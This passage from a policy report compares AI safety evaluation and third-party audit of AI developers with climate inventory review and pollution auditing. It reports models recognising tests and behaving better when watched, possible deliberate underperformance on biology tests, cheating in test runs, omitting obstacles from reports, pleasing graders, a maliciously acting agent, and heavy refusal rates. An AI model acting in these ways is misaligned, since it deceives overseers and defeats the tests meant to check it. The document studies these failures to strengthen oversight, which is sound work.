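(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4 percent.

An assessor should be required to document its own elicitation as carefully as the developer does. It should also have access to a version of the model without trained refusals.

When several assessors test the same model for a dangerous capability, a regulator should use the highest score that holds up to checking rather than simply average the results. Averaging is usually best for competent measurements of a factory's emissions. But if three teams testing a model get 20, 24 and 55 percent, the third has probably found something the other two missed, and an average of 33 percent would hide it. Before relying on the 55 percent, the regulator should check that it did not come from luck, a scoring error or leaked answers.

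### Predicting a score from other scores

Inventory reviewers can notice when a country's implied emission factor for cement is far from other countries', even though they cannot measure its kilns. An AI reviewer could similarly predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others, and ask the developer about any large difference between the predicted and reported scores.

This works only if models that score high on one test tend to score high on others. ARC Prize lists 37 models from June to November 2026 with scores on both of its older puzzle sets, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. These are closely related tests from one organisation, and scores on virology and cyberattack tests may well be less strongly correlated.

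Nine of the models scored between 88 and 92 percent on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2 their scores ran from 57.5 to 65.8, with a median of 61.3 and a standard deviation of 2.2. Now suppose that a developer's new model scores 90 percent on the first test, and the developer reports 50 percent on the second. That is

(50 − 61.3) ÷ 2.2 = −5.1

standard deviations from the median. The UNFCCC secretariat flags emission factors more than two standard deviations away, so by its rule the reviewer should ask what happened.

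The same rule would flag one of the nine real models, GLM-5.3-Flash, whose score of 65.8 percent is just above the upper limit of 65.7. ARC Prize verified that score, so this would be a false alarm. The choice of comparison group matters even more. If the reviewer starts the group at 87 percent instead of 88, three more models enter it, including Qwen3.8-27B, which scored only 42.4 percent on the second test. The standard deviation then rises to 6.5 and the normal range becomes 48 to 74, so the suspicious report of 50 percent falls within it.

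OpenAI carried out an informal check of this kind when it doubted GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent result. Outsiders did the same for o3-mini's FrontierMath results. Epoch had found that the model solved easy problems at a higher rate than hard ones, as expected. But OpenAI had reported very similar scores for the hard problems and for the whole set, and *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the two patterns are inconsistent. A reviewer could have raised this question without running any tests.

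For danger tests, the check has an advantage that inventory review lacks. If a ministry under-reports clinker and emissions in the same proportion, its emission factor still looks normal. An AI developer could likewise escape notice by using weak elicitation on every test, but the low general scores would make its product look bad in its advertising. A developer that wants its model to look capable to customers and harmless to regulators has to report general scores and danger scores that do not match. The check would be strongest if outsiders supplied the general scores and the developer supplied only the danger score.

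GPT-6.2 Astra is a mild real example. OpenAI calls it one of its two most capable released models for cybersecurity, and it scored nearly 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup. Yet Mowshowitz reported that its results on some biological tests fell slightly, and worried that the model might be underperforming on purpose. Mowshowitz said the worry came more from a general concern about such behaviour than from the scores. A small fall could easily be due to chance, and it would be sensible to repeat the tests with documented elicitation.

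#### What would cause false alarms

ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and Gemini 4 Argon at 91.3 and 97.46 percent. Although the models score about the same on ARC-AGI-2, a reviewer comparing them would find a gap of 90 points on ARC-AGI-3. About 48 of those points come from the difference in setups, because Argon's 97.46 percent was measured on the adapted setup and it gets 49.8 percent on the standard one. The remaining 42 could reflect real progress, since Argon appeared three months later, or a better fit between Google's model and the standard software.

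Other innocent causes are easy to find.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The test used for the prediction is too easy | Ten models tie at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, but those with an ARC-AGI-3 score range from 35 to 100 percent |
| The model is a specialist | A tiny model trained from scratch scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, which says little about its other abilities |
| Two tests share a label but measure different things | GPT-6.2 Astra got four times the previous best score on one "alignment" measure, while a reviewer found it badly aligned in use |
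| The developer made the model safer | A company removes dangerous biology from the training data, so the model is good at science in general but poor at virology |

The alignment example comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model earned its high score by asking permission and keeping personal data private in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz complained that the model often misreads what its user wants and tries to please whoever grades its work. The score and the complaint could both be accurate.

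An outlier should lead to a question, and should count against the developer only if the answer is poor. A company that has removed dangerous knowledge from its model has especially good reason to object to a false alarm, because the check would single it out for doing the right thing. It should be able to respond by describing what it removed and letting an assessor try to restore the ability. Similarly, the country with the cement factor of 0.44 could clear itself by showing how much slag its kilns used.

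Fast progress in AI makes the check harder to maintain. Cement chemistry is the same every year, so reviewers can compare an emission factor with decades of data. But an AI model much better than its predecessors will look abnormal under any formula fitted to them. Reviewers would need to update the comparison group every few months, using the same version of each test and similar elicitation for every model. No regulator currently has comparison data like this for tests of dangerous capabilities, and collecting it would probably be more useful than refining the statistics.

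### Models that recognise a test

The comparison with inventories has mostly held so far. Developers and countries both choose their methods, and outsiders can question those choices or repeat the work. But unlike a gas, a model may behave differently when it is measured, because it sometimes recognises that it is in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz describes the older model as already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without saying so. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the increase, because it weakens the reassuring results elsewhere in the report.

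The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 10 percent of real tasks, recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will see it overstep in

10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2 percent

of tests. If the next model is no better behaved but recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 1 percent. The developer could honestly report that it had halved the problem.

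This makes some good results hard to interpret. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. Without the safeguards used in the product, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped 48 percent of the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases. The drop is too large to dismiss, and training may well have fixed the fault, but readers cannot tell from the figure alone whether the model has learned to respect limits or to recognize when it is being tested.

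An independent retest can catch a false score, fill in a missing test and correct for weak elicitation. But if the model recognises the assessor's test as readily as the developer's, the assessor and developer will both get the same wrong answer, and their agreement will give false confidence. Unlike two people who copy the same bad statistic, they will each have made a real measurement.

Tests of how a model tends to behave are the most affected, because they try to predict what it will do when nobody is testing it. High scores on ability remain trustworthy, since a model cannot pretend to solve a problem that it cannot solve. Low scores on ability fall in between, because they now depend on the model's cooperation as well as on how well the tester elicits the ability.

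Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and by reporting how often a model appeared to suspect a test. A rule could require them to report this rate beside every behaviour score, much as climate inventories must include uncertainty estimates. The rate would be a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

A factory manager could also run the plant more cleanly on inspection day. But a monitoring station that samples the air all year would record what the factory released on other days, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

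### Nothing outside adds up what a model can do

SF6 that escapes in Germany collects in the shared atmosphere, where scientists can measure it even if nobody reported it. But people can observe an AI model's ability only by using the model, and then only on the task they tried.

Public achievements come closest to an outside trace. OpenAI had good reason to doubt GPT-5.6 Sol's low puzzle score, partly because outsiders had streamed the model playing commercial games and one user had shown it beating a randomised challenge in a game released after its training data ended. Mathematical proofs are even clearer evidence. Faisal notes that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who can follow such a proof can tell that the model is exceptionally strong at mathematics without relying on Anthropic's model report.

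A model's achievements set a lower limit on its ability, as a high test score does. They are least useful for assessing dangerous abilities, where regulators most need evidence, because nobody publishes a successful weapon design to show what a model can do. A reviewer could still use achievements in the outlier check. If a model has proved famous theorems and its developer reports that it fails undergraduate chemistry, the reviewer should ask how the developer ran the test.

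Incident reports cover harmful uses, but they mix several things together. Suppose people try to misuse model A 10,000 times. Its safeguards stop 99 percent of the attempts, and the model is good enough to make 10 percent of the rest succeed. Model B attracts only 100 attempts. Its safeguards stop half, and 20 percent of the rest succeed:

- Model A: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 10 incidents
- Model B: 100 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 10 incidents

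If models A and B are each used in ten harmful incidents, and victims notice and report half of them, each model has five incidents on record, even if model B is twice as capable at the harmful task and has far weaker safeguards. Scientists can use weather data to trace a gas to its source, but no comparable data exist on how many people tried to misuse a model and gave up.

A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a model completes a million tasks without a serious incident, and any incident would have been detected, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, because a model with that rate would complete a million tasks safely about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a billion tasks would produce about 3,000 incidents. Incidents also come too late to inform the decision to release the model, although they can improve the next test, as the Hugging Face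 incident did.

Usage records provide richer evidence, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can see how often people ask for dangerous help, how often the safeguards fail and how often the model oversteps its instructions in ordinary work. An assessor could even use these records to test for evaluation awareness. If a model oversteps in 2 percent of tests and 10 percent of comparable real tasks, something is wrong with the tests. The assessor could compare the two rates using a random sample of records, with names and private details removed.

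The developer keeps these records and could leave out an awkward part of them, just as it could leave out a test. They are more like a ministry's fuel statistics than a measurement of the air. They also do not exist for a model that people download and run on their own machines, because the developer does not see how they use it.

Users' complaints are harder for a developer to control. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Within days of the release, Mowshowitz had collected mostly negative reactions from users and warned that the model tends to go beyond its assignment and to work for a grader's approval. The two accounts differ in detail but broadly agree, and one came from outside OpenAI. Annoyed users are more likely to write than satisfied ones, so complaints can show that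 a fault exists but not how common it is.

None of these substitutes works for a model that a company uses only in-house. There are no customers to complain, outsiders cannot retest the model, and any achievements or incidents become public only if the company announces them. An outsider could perhaps tell from a data centre's electricity use that the company was running something large, but an assessor would need the company to grant access to find out what the model can do.

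## Trials of outside review at AI companies, and an experiment on who pays the auditor

A few AI companies have let outsiders see unpublished evidence about their models. These trials are the closest AI has come to an expert review team. In each trial, the company chose the reviewer and kept some control over what the reviewer saw or published. A field experiment on pollution auditors in India suggests that such terms can matter a great deal.

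### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given METR, an evaluation organisation, three of its risk arguments to review. METR takes no payment for this kind of work, but companies give it free access to models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

The earliest review concerned "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw material including the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, one of which was that no one had seen the model underperform on purpose.

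One of Anthropic's answers was that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. METR asked for details, which someone who had read only the published text would have had no reason to do. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

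METR wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed, so Anthropic let it contact staff privately. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. That is thin evidence. If one in five of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, an interview with one of them chosen at random would miss the problem 80 percent of the time. Ten interviews would miss it

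0.8¹⁰ = 11 percent

of the time.

The table compares this review with the two that followed, using dates and counts from METR's documents.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | Opus 4.6, sabotage | Opus 4.6, automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and publication | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | 6 March to 8 May 2026 |
| Unpublished evidence | Full report, internal critique, test samples, checklist, one interview | Full report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal critique |
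| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but because of other evidence |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed | 1 significant and 1 minor issue expected to go |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Review for confidential information | Veto | Veto |

In the second review, METR cited evidence from its own test runs. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 of them and the previous model in 5, although it had not searched for cheating in the same way in both. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) argues that this behaviour is in tension with Anthropic's claim that training had largely given the model an honest character. METR also thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's tests.

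Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments with one test had methodological problems. The test measures whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other results.

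#### A survey with a missing answer

The third review went worse for Anthropic. The company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

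The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If sixteen people had each put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But during the review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) counted this as a significant fault in how Anthropic presented its evidence. An inventory compiler would make the same mistake by entering "not occurring" for a source that nobody had estimated. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

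METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. In the second review, weeks of use without a major incident had similarly added to METR's confidence.

This reasoning is sensible for a model already in use, but a reviewer who had to judge a model before release could not use it. All three reviews came after release, too late to influence the decision to release.

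Outside review has not become routine at Anthropic either. The company published another risk report in August 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, could have requested an external review but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI got an outside review before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model that anyone can download, so OpenAI could not recall it once it was out. To estimate what a well-equipped attacker might achieve, OpenAI planned to train versions of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cyberattacks. It first tried this method on an older model, o4-mini, and asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method.

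The reviewers read a draft paper, details of the training data and test records from the o4-mini trial. They also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors, according to OpenAI. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that dealt with catastrophic risk, improved the tests or the elicitation, and could be carried out within 14 business days.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for asking outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the work. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) points out that few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skills for training experiments on that scale.

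The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 and used the advice when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, which would help the model on the tests that mattered most, and built a new troubleshooting test from unpublished procedures. It declined to apply one stronger form of elicitation to every test because it expected little gain from full reruns.

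METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 of them as adopted, while the tally in METR (2025) is 8. The difference is probably a request for clear criteria for calling a model highly dangerous, a request METR regarded as only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them.

OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory procedures, so that one test could have decided the outcome. The reviewers could help OpenAI measure performance on ProtocolQA more accurately, but without the threshold they could not check whether OpenAI had drawn the right conclusion from the score.

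METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI made it remove a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. METR disclosed the removal and said that its conclusions had not changed.

### Two rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Both published their results on 27 August. Each relaxed some of its models' outer safeguards so that the tests could run.

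Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found a model that seemed seriously misaligned when they tested each other's systems, but both found faults. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in tests for made-up facts. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.

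A competitor has the skill to run difficult tests and a commercial reason to find faults. It also has a reason to be gentle, because its rival is testing its models at the same time and will publish on the same day. OpenAI seems to have been fair in at least one case, where it allowed for errors by the automatic grader and found that Claude did as well as OpenAI's own model, o3, at resisting one kind of attempt to get around a model's safeguards.

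OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. It is also unclear whether the exercise changed any model. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had since launched.

The arrangement depended on goodwill. Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute that both companies called unrelated to the tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

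### How much assurance a review can give

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, sees outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal work. By that standard, the gpt-oss review went well, because outside experts improved the company's experiment.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify what companies claim. This requires different terms. A helpful critic can work within limits that the company sets, but a verifier has to be free to look where the company would rather it did not. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

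- *AAL-1* is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular AI system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models.
- *AAL-2* gives auditors more unpublished information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
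- *AAL-3* would take still fewer of the company's claims on trust. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- *AAL-4* would let auditors rule out any deception large enough to matter. It is not feasible yet either.

METR's reviews of Anthropic would probably count as AAL-1, with a few features of AAL-2, such as the attempt to interview staff. Inventory review is harder to place because it covers a country's whole inventory, but reviewers take most national statistics on trust and so could not rule out a false coal figure. Its advantage over the AI trials is that no government can rewrite the rules for its own review.

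| | Inventory review under the Paris Agreement | AI trials so far | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of reviewer | UNFCCC secretariat | The company | Independent auditors, with standard terms to stop companies shopping for lenient ones |
| Access | Public tables and documents, plus confidential data; visits need consent | Whatever the company agrees to share | Model internals, training processes, records of decisions and staff interviews, according to the level |
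| Questions | Part of every review, with time limits for replies | By agreement, from a one-hour session to weeks of messages | Auditors set their own criteria and can widen the scope |
| Publication | The secretariat publishes the final report | The company reviews the text, and could sometimes veto it | A standard report, with a redacted version for the public |
| Payment | Reviewers' time is unpaid | METR takes none; OpenAI offers to pay its assessors | Disclosure of financial ties, and a search for alternatives to payment by the company |

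Under OpenAI's terms, payment never depends on an assessor's findings. The company therefore can't reward favorable findings with a higher fee, but an assessor may still worry about whether it will be invited back. METR takes no fee, but it needs access to models, so it has a similar reason to be careful. Its published criticisms suggest that this has not silenced it, though we can't know what it might have written under other terms.

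Some of the proposal's authors also have an interest in its adoption. They work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess, or might assess, AI companies, and demand for that work would grow if audits became standard. The argument could still be right, but their interest makes evidence from outside the AI industry useful.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. An outside auditor measures the plant's air and water pollution and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly.

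Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
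- Independent technicians returned to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where an invented figure would make a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

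Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Firms that worked under both the old and new rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference did not come simply from better auditors joining.

Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. This modest average reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. The experiment therefore showed that honest audits could change how plants operated as well as the figures auditors reported.

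The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the results cannot show how much each part contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment, for example, might not get the same effect.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the problem that carries over most directly to AI. An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, whether it measures smoke or reads a model report. The Gujarat results are strong evidence that this conflict can ruin an audit system even when the auditors are qualified and have a clear standard to apply.

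These findings are not evidence that AI assessors falsify results. METR publishes its disagreements with the companies it reviews, which a thoroughly captured auditor would not do. But the first AI assessors are mostly research organisations with reputations to protect, and commercial firms competing for contracts may behave differently.

A common pool would be easy to set up. Suppose that each of six companies gets a yearly audit of 600 working days at $2,000 a day. The total is

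6 × 600 × $2,000 = $7.2 million,

or $1.2 million for each company, a small sum for any large developer. A public body could collect the money and pay the auditors, so that no company could reward a favourable report or punish a critical one.

Random assignment is harder with so few participants. If only four organisations can judge a test of biological weapons skills, and two of them already advise the company, the draw is between the remaining two. That would still stop the company from picking the more lenient one. But it would force the company to share its secrets with an auditor it had not chosen and might not trust, so the public body would have to check every auditor's security before the draw.

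Repeat checks would need the most adaptation. In Gujarat, a technician could repeat a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. Someone repeating an AI evaluation would need the same model version, software and reasoning effort, because settings alone can change a score by tens of points. A judgement such as "the risk is very low" has no reading to repeat, but a second reviewer could still check smaller facts behind it, such as how many of the 16 employees had answered the survey question.

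Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, so an honest report had consequences. Better auditors would make AI companies' reports more truthful, but that alone might not make their models safer.

### When the company hires the auditor

Europe's emissions trading system uses a compromise. A power station or factory must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, so it has a financial reason to underreport. It hires and pays its own verifier, but the verifier must be accredited by a national body, which supervises its work and can withdraw the accreditation. A lead auditor must also take a break after five consecutive years with the same operator.

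A verifier that must be accredited can lose its accreditation as well as its client. Requiring accreditation is probably better than leaving the choice of verifier entirely to the company, but it doesn't guarantee accurate reports. Gujarat's auditors also needed official certification, and most of the plants that broke the particle limit still received a clean report. Verifiers have to believe they could lose their accreditation, so somebody has to check their work regularly.

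European verifiers have an advantage over UN inventory reviewers because they normally visit the site and can check the report against the plant's fuel records and meters. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be the company's original test records rather than its summary of them.

The White House has chosen an arrangement closer to Gujarat's old system. In September 2026 it reached an accord on AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its AI task force met the six companies in December and set a deadline for hiring external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December, and dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

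So each company will choose its auditor before the standards for its internal controls are due. An auditor hired in December may have to agree with its client on the scope of its work, much as METR worked within the limits OpenAI set for gpt-oss. The accord is also nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

An audit executive, who has a commercial interest in selling such services, has criticised the accord in *Fortune*. The Gujarat experiment is a better reason for concern, because the researchers had no audits to sell and measured the pollution themselves.

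The accord could still be useful, because six large companies will have to find auditors, negotiate access and learn how to answer an outsider's questions. The task force could reduce the conflict of interest without a new law by asking the companies to pay into a common pool and accept auditors that someone else assigns. If they refused, the task force could at least ask them to disclose each auditor's fee, scope and right to publish. Brundage and colleagues also suggest waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and a body with power to discipline auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

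### Evidence that nobody can publish

Even with better payment rules, outside review at AI companies would still differ from climate review in how much of the material is public. Inventory reviewers read public material, apart from some confidential business data, so a scientist who distrusts a review can repeat much of it.

Much of the decisive evidence in AI is secret, because details of how a developer trains its models are valuable to competitors and details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. A training method may lose its commercial value after a few years, but a dangerous laboratory procedure may stay dangerous for decades.

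OpenAI's contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so an assessor who tests an early version needs written permission to publish the results. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, when the model would be several generations old. Trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret.

#### Redacted reports

The usual way to protect sensitive information in a published report is to remove the sensitive passages and let an independent reader check the removals. METR has tried this with Anthropic. It judged whether Anthropic's reasons for each redaction were acceptable, whether secrecy justified the loss to the public, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

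The method worked fairly well for passages that Anthropic had marked as redacted. In the 2025 review, METR found that the only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for its predecessor, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had withheld. Much like a notation key, this shows readers where the gap is and roughly what belongs in it.

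Of the five redactions in February 2026, Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property. METR found that one of these four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought that part of one redacted passage could have been made public with little harm. Only someone who had read the redacted text could have made these small corrections.

Counting redactions can badly mislead, however, because a developer can avoid a redaction by leaving an awkward fact out of the report. Anthropic asked METR to assess no redactions in the report's section on automated research, yet that section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that evidence or the other information it had shared in private messages. The problems with the hidden side-task experiments, for example, became public through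 METR's review.

A better rule would require the developer to list all the evidence behind each main claim, published or not, and to give a reason for each item it withholds. The reviewer could then confirm that, to its knowledge, the list was complete. For the survey, the list might have shown that 16 people were asked and 15 answered directly, which would not have revealed anything confidential.

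Vetoes are a separate problem, because readers cannot tell how many reviews a company has suppressed. If a company commissions ten reviews, three of them critical, and blocks two of the critical ones, the public sees eight reviews, of which only one is critical. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so its absence would have been noticeable if Anthropic had vetoed it. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information. That seems right, since redaction can protect any secret that a general veto could.

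#### Reading on the premises

Brundage and colleagues suggest that when material is too sensitive to send out, a few members of the audit team read it at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers this kind of access.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's premises. The original plan allowed two days, but the data had limitations, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to examine more data and run further experiments. They could not query the main model involved, which even OpenAI's own researchers were barred from using.

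On-site access can therefore protect secrets and still fail as a check if the visit is too short or the important model is missing. An inventory team normally visits a country for a week, after weeks of reading and questions. AI auditors need at least as much time, because the records of a single incident can be far too long for people to read. OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing that METR used on the Hugging Face records.

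That experience also bears on another proposal by Brundage and colleagues, to have AI summarise material that auditors may not see directly. METR relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the records, and found one analysis substantially misleading because it did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. METR could correct the mistake because it had the original records, but an auditor with only the summary could not have. For now, this makes AI summaries the weakest of the proposed answers.

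#### Secrets that need not be secret

Some information that companies withhold seems to need little protection. If OpenAI published the ProtocolQA score at which it would call a model highly dangerous, it would reveal no training method and give an attacker almost nothing to use. OpenAI's own staff are best placed to train a model to score just below that threshold, and they can already find out what it is, so publishing it should add little to that risk.

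For a test of dangerous biology, the division might look like this:

| Who may see it | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The score, the number of attempts, the type of elicitation, the threshold and a list of withheld evidence |
| The auditor, under a confidentiality agreement | The questions, sample answers, staff surveys and drafts of the report |
| A few auditors on the premises | Full test records, training details and the version without safeguards |

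The public could then check whether the developer had applied its own threshold, while the auditor checked whether the score was credible. Readers would still have to trust the auditor about everything in the lower two rows, because they have no equivalent of an inventory's open tables. Who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats the work therefore matter more in AI than in climate reporting.

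## What followed when a report was missing or found wrong

Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close after a bad audit. No international body has that kind of power over a government, but under the Kyoto Protocol a country that could not produce a reliable inventory could lose the right to sell emissions credits. Several countries lost that right, and at least three regained it within about seven months. The Paris Agreement has no comparable penalty. The first disputes over AI reporting laws date only from 2026.

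### From a reviewer's finding to a case

Most faults that Kyoto reviewers found ended with a correction, a recommendation or an adjustment. But if a country had broken a mandatory rule and did not fix the problem during the review, the team could list it in its report as a "question of implementation", which went to the Compliance Committee, a body separate from the review teams. The committee had a branch that gave advice and an enforcement branch, made up of legal experts from developed and developing countries, that could impose penalties.

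According to UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012) and the decisions in individual cases, a dispute about reporting went through these steps:

1. The committee assigned the question to a branch, which decided whether to proceed.
2. The branch invited outside experts, including members of the review team. The country could reply in writing and ask for a hearing.
3. The branch adopted a preliminary finding.
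4. The country could reply again.
5. The branch confirmed or changed its finding, and any penalty applied immediately.

The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee had received 36 reviews of countries' first Kyoto reports by October 2008, and only two raised such a question, according to its *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2008). One concerned Greece, and the other concerned Canada's registry, the electronic system that records who holds emissions credits. The enforcement branch dropped the Canadian case in June 2008, a day after the hearing. The whole committee had a planned budget of about $2.1 million for two years, so enforcement was cheap compared with the reviews that supplied the cases.

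### Greece loses its inventory team

Greece had hired the National Observatory of Athens to compile its inventory. The contract expired in early 2007, and the environment ministry did nothing to make sure the work continued, according to Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*. The inventory due on 15 April 2007 reached the UN on 23 November.

Reviewers could correct some of Greece's doubtful estimates with adjustments, but these could not show whether Greece could produce an inventory the following year. The review team could not establish who was now responsible for what, or whether the old compilers had passed on their knowledge. It also had no chance to meet the new staff, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008).

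| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2007 | The secretariat receives the review team's question |
| 22 January 2008 | The enforcement branch decides to proceed |
| 4 to 5 March | Hearing |
| 6 March | Preliminary finding against Greece |
| 17 April | Final decision, by eight votes to one, and suspension from emissions trading |
| 16 July | Greece submits a plan for repairs |
| 7 October | The branch asks for a better plan |
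| 17 October | The UN publishes the report of a new in-country review |
| 27 October | Greece submits the revised plan and asks for reinstatement |
| 13 November | Reinstatement |

By the final decision, Greece had delivered its 2008 inventory on time. The branch replied that this did not by itself show that the system met the rules. It wanted evidence that the system could keep working after the next change of staff, so it required another visit by reviewers.

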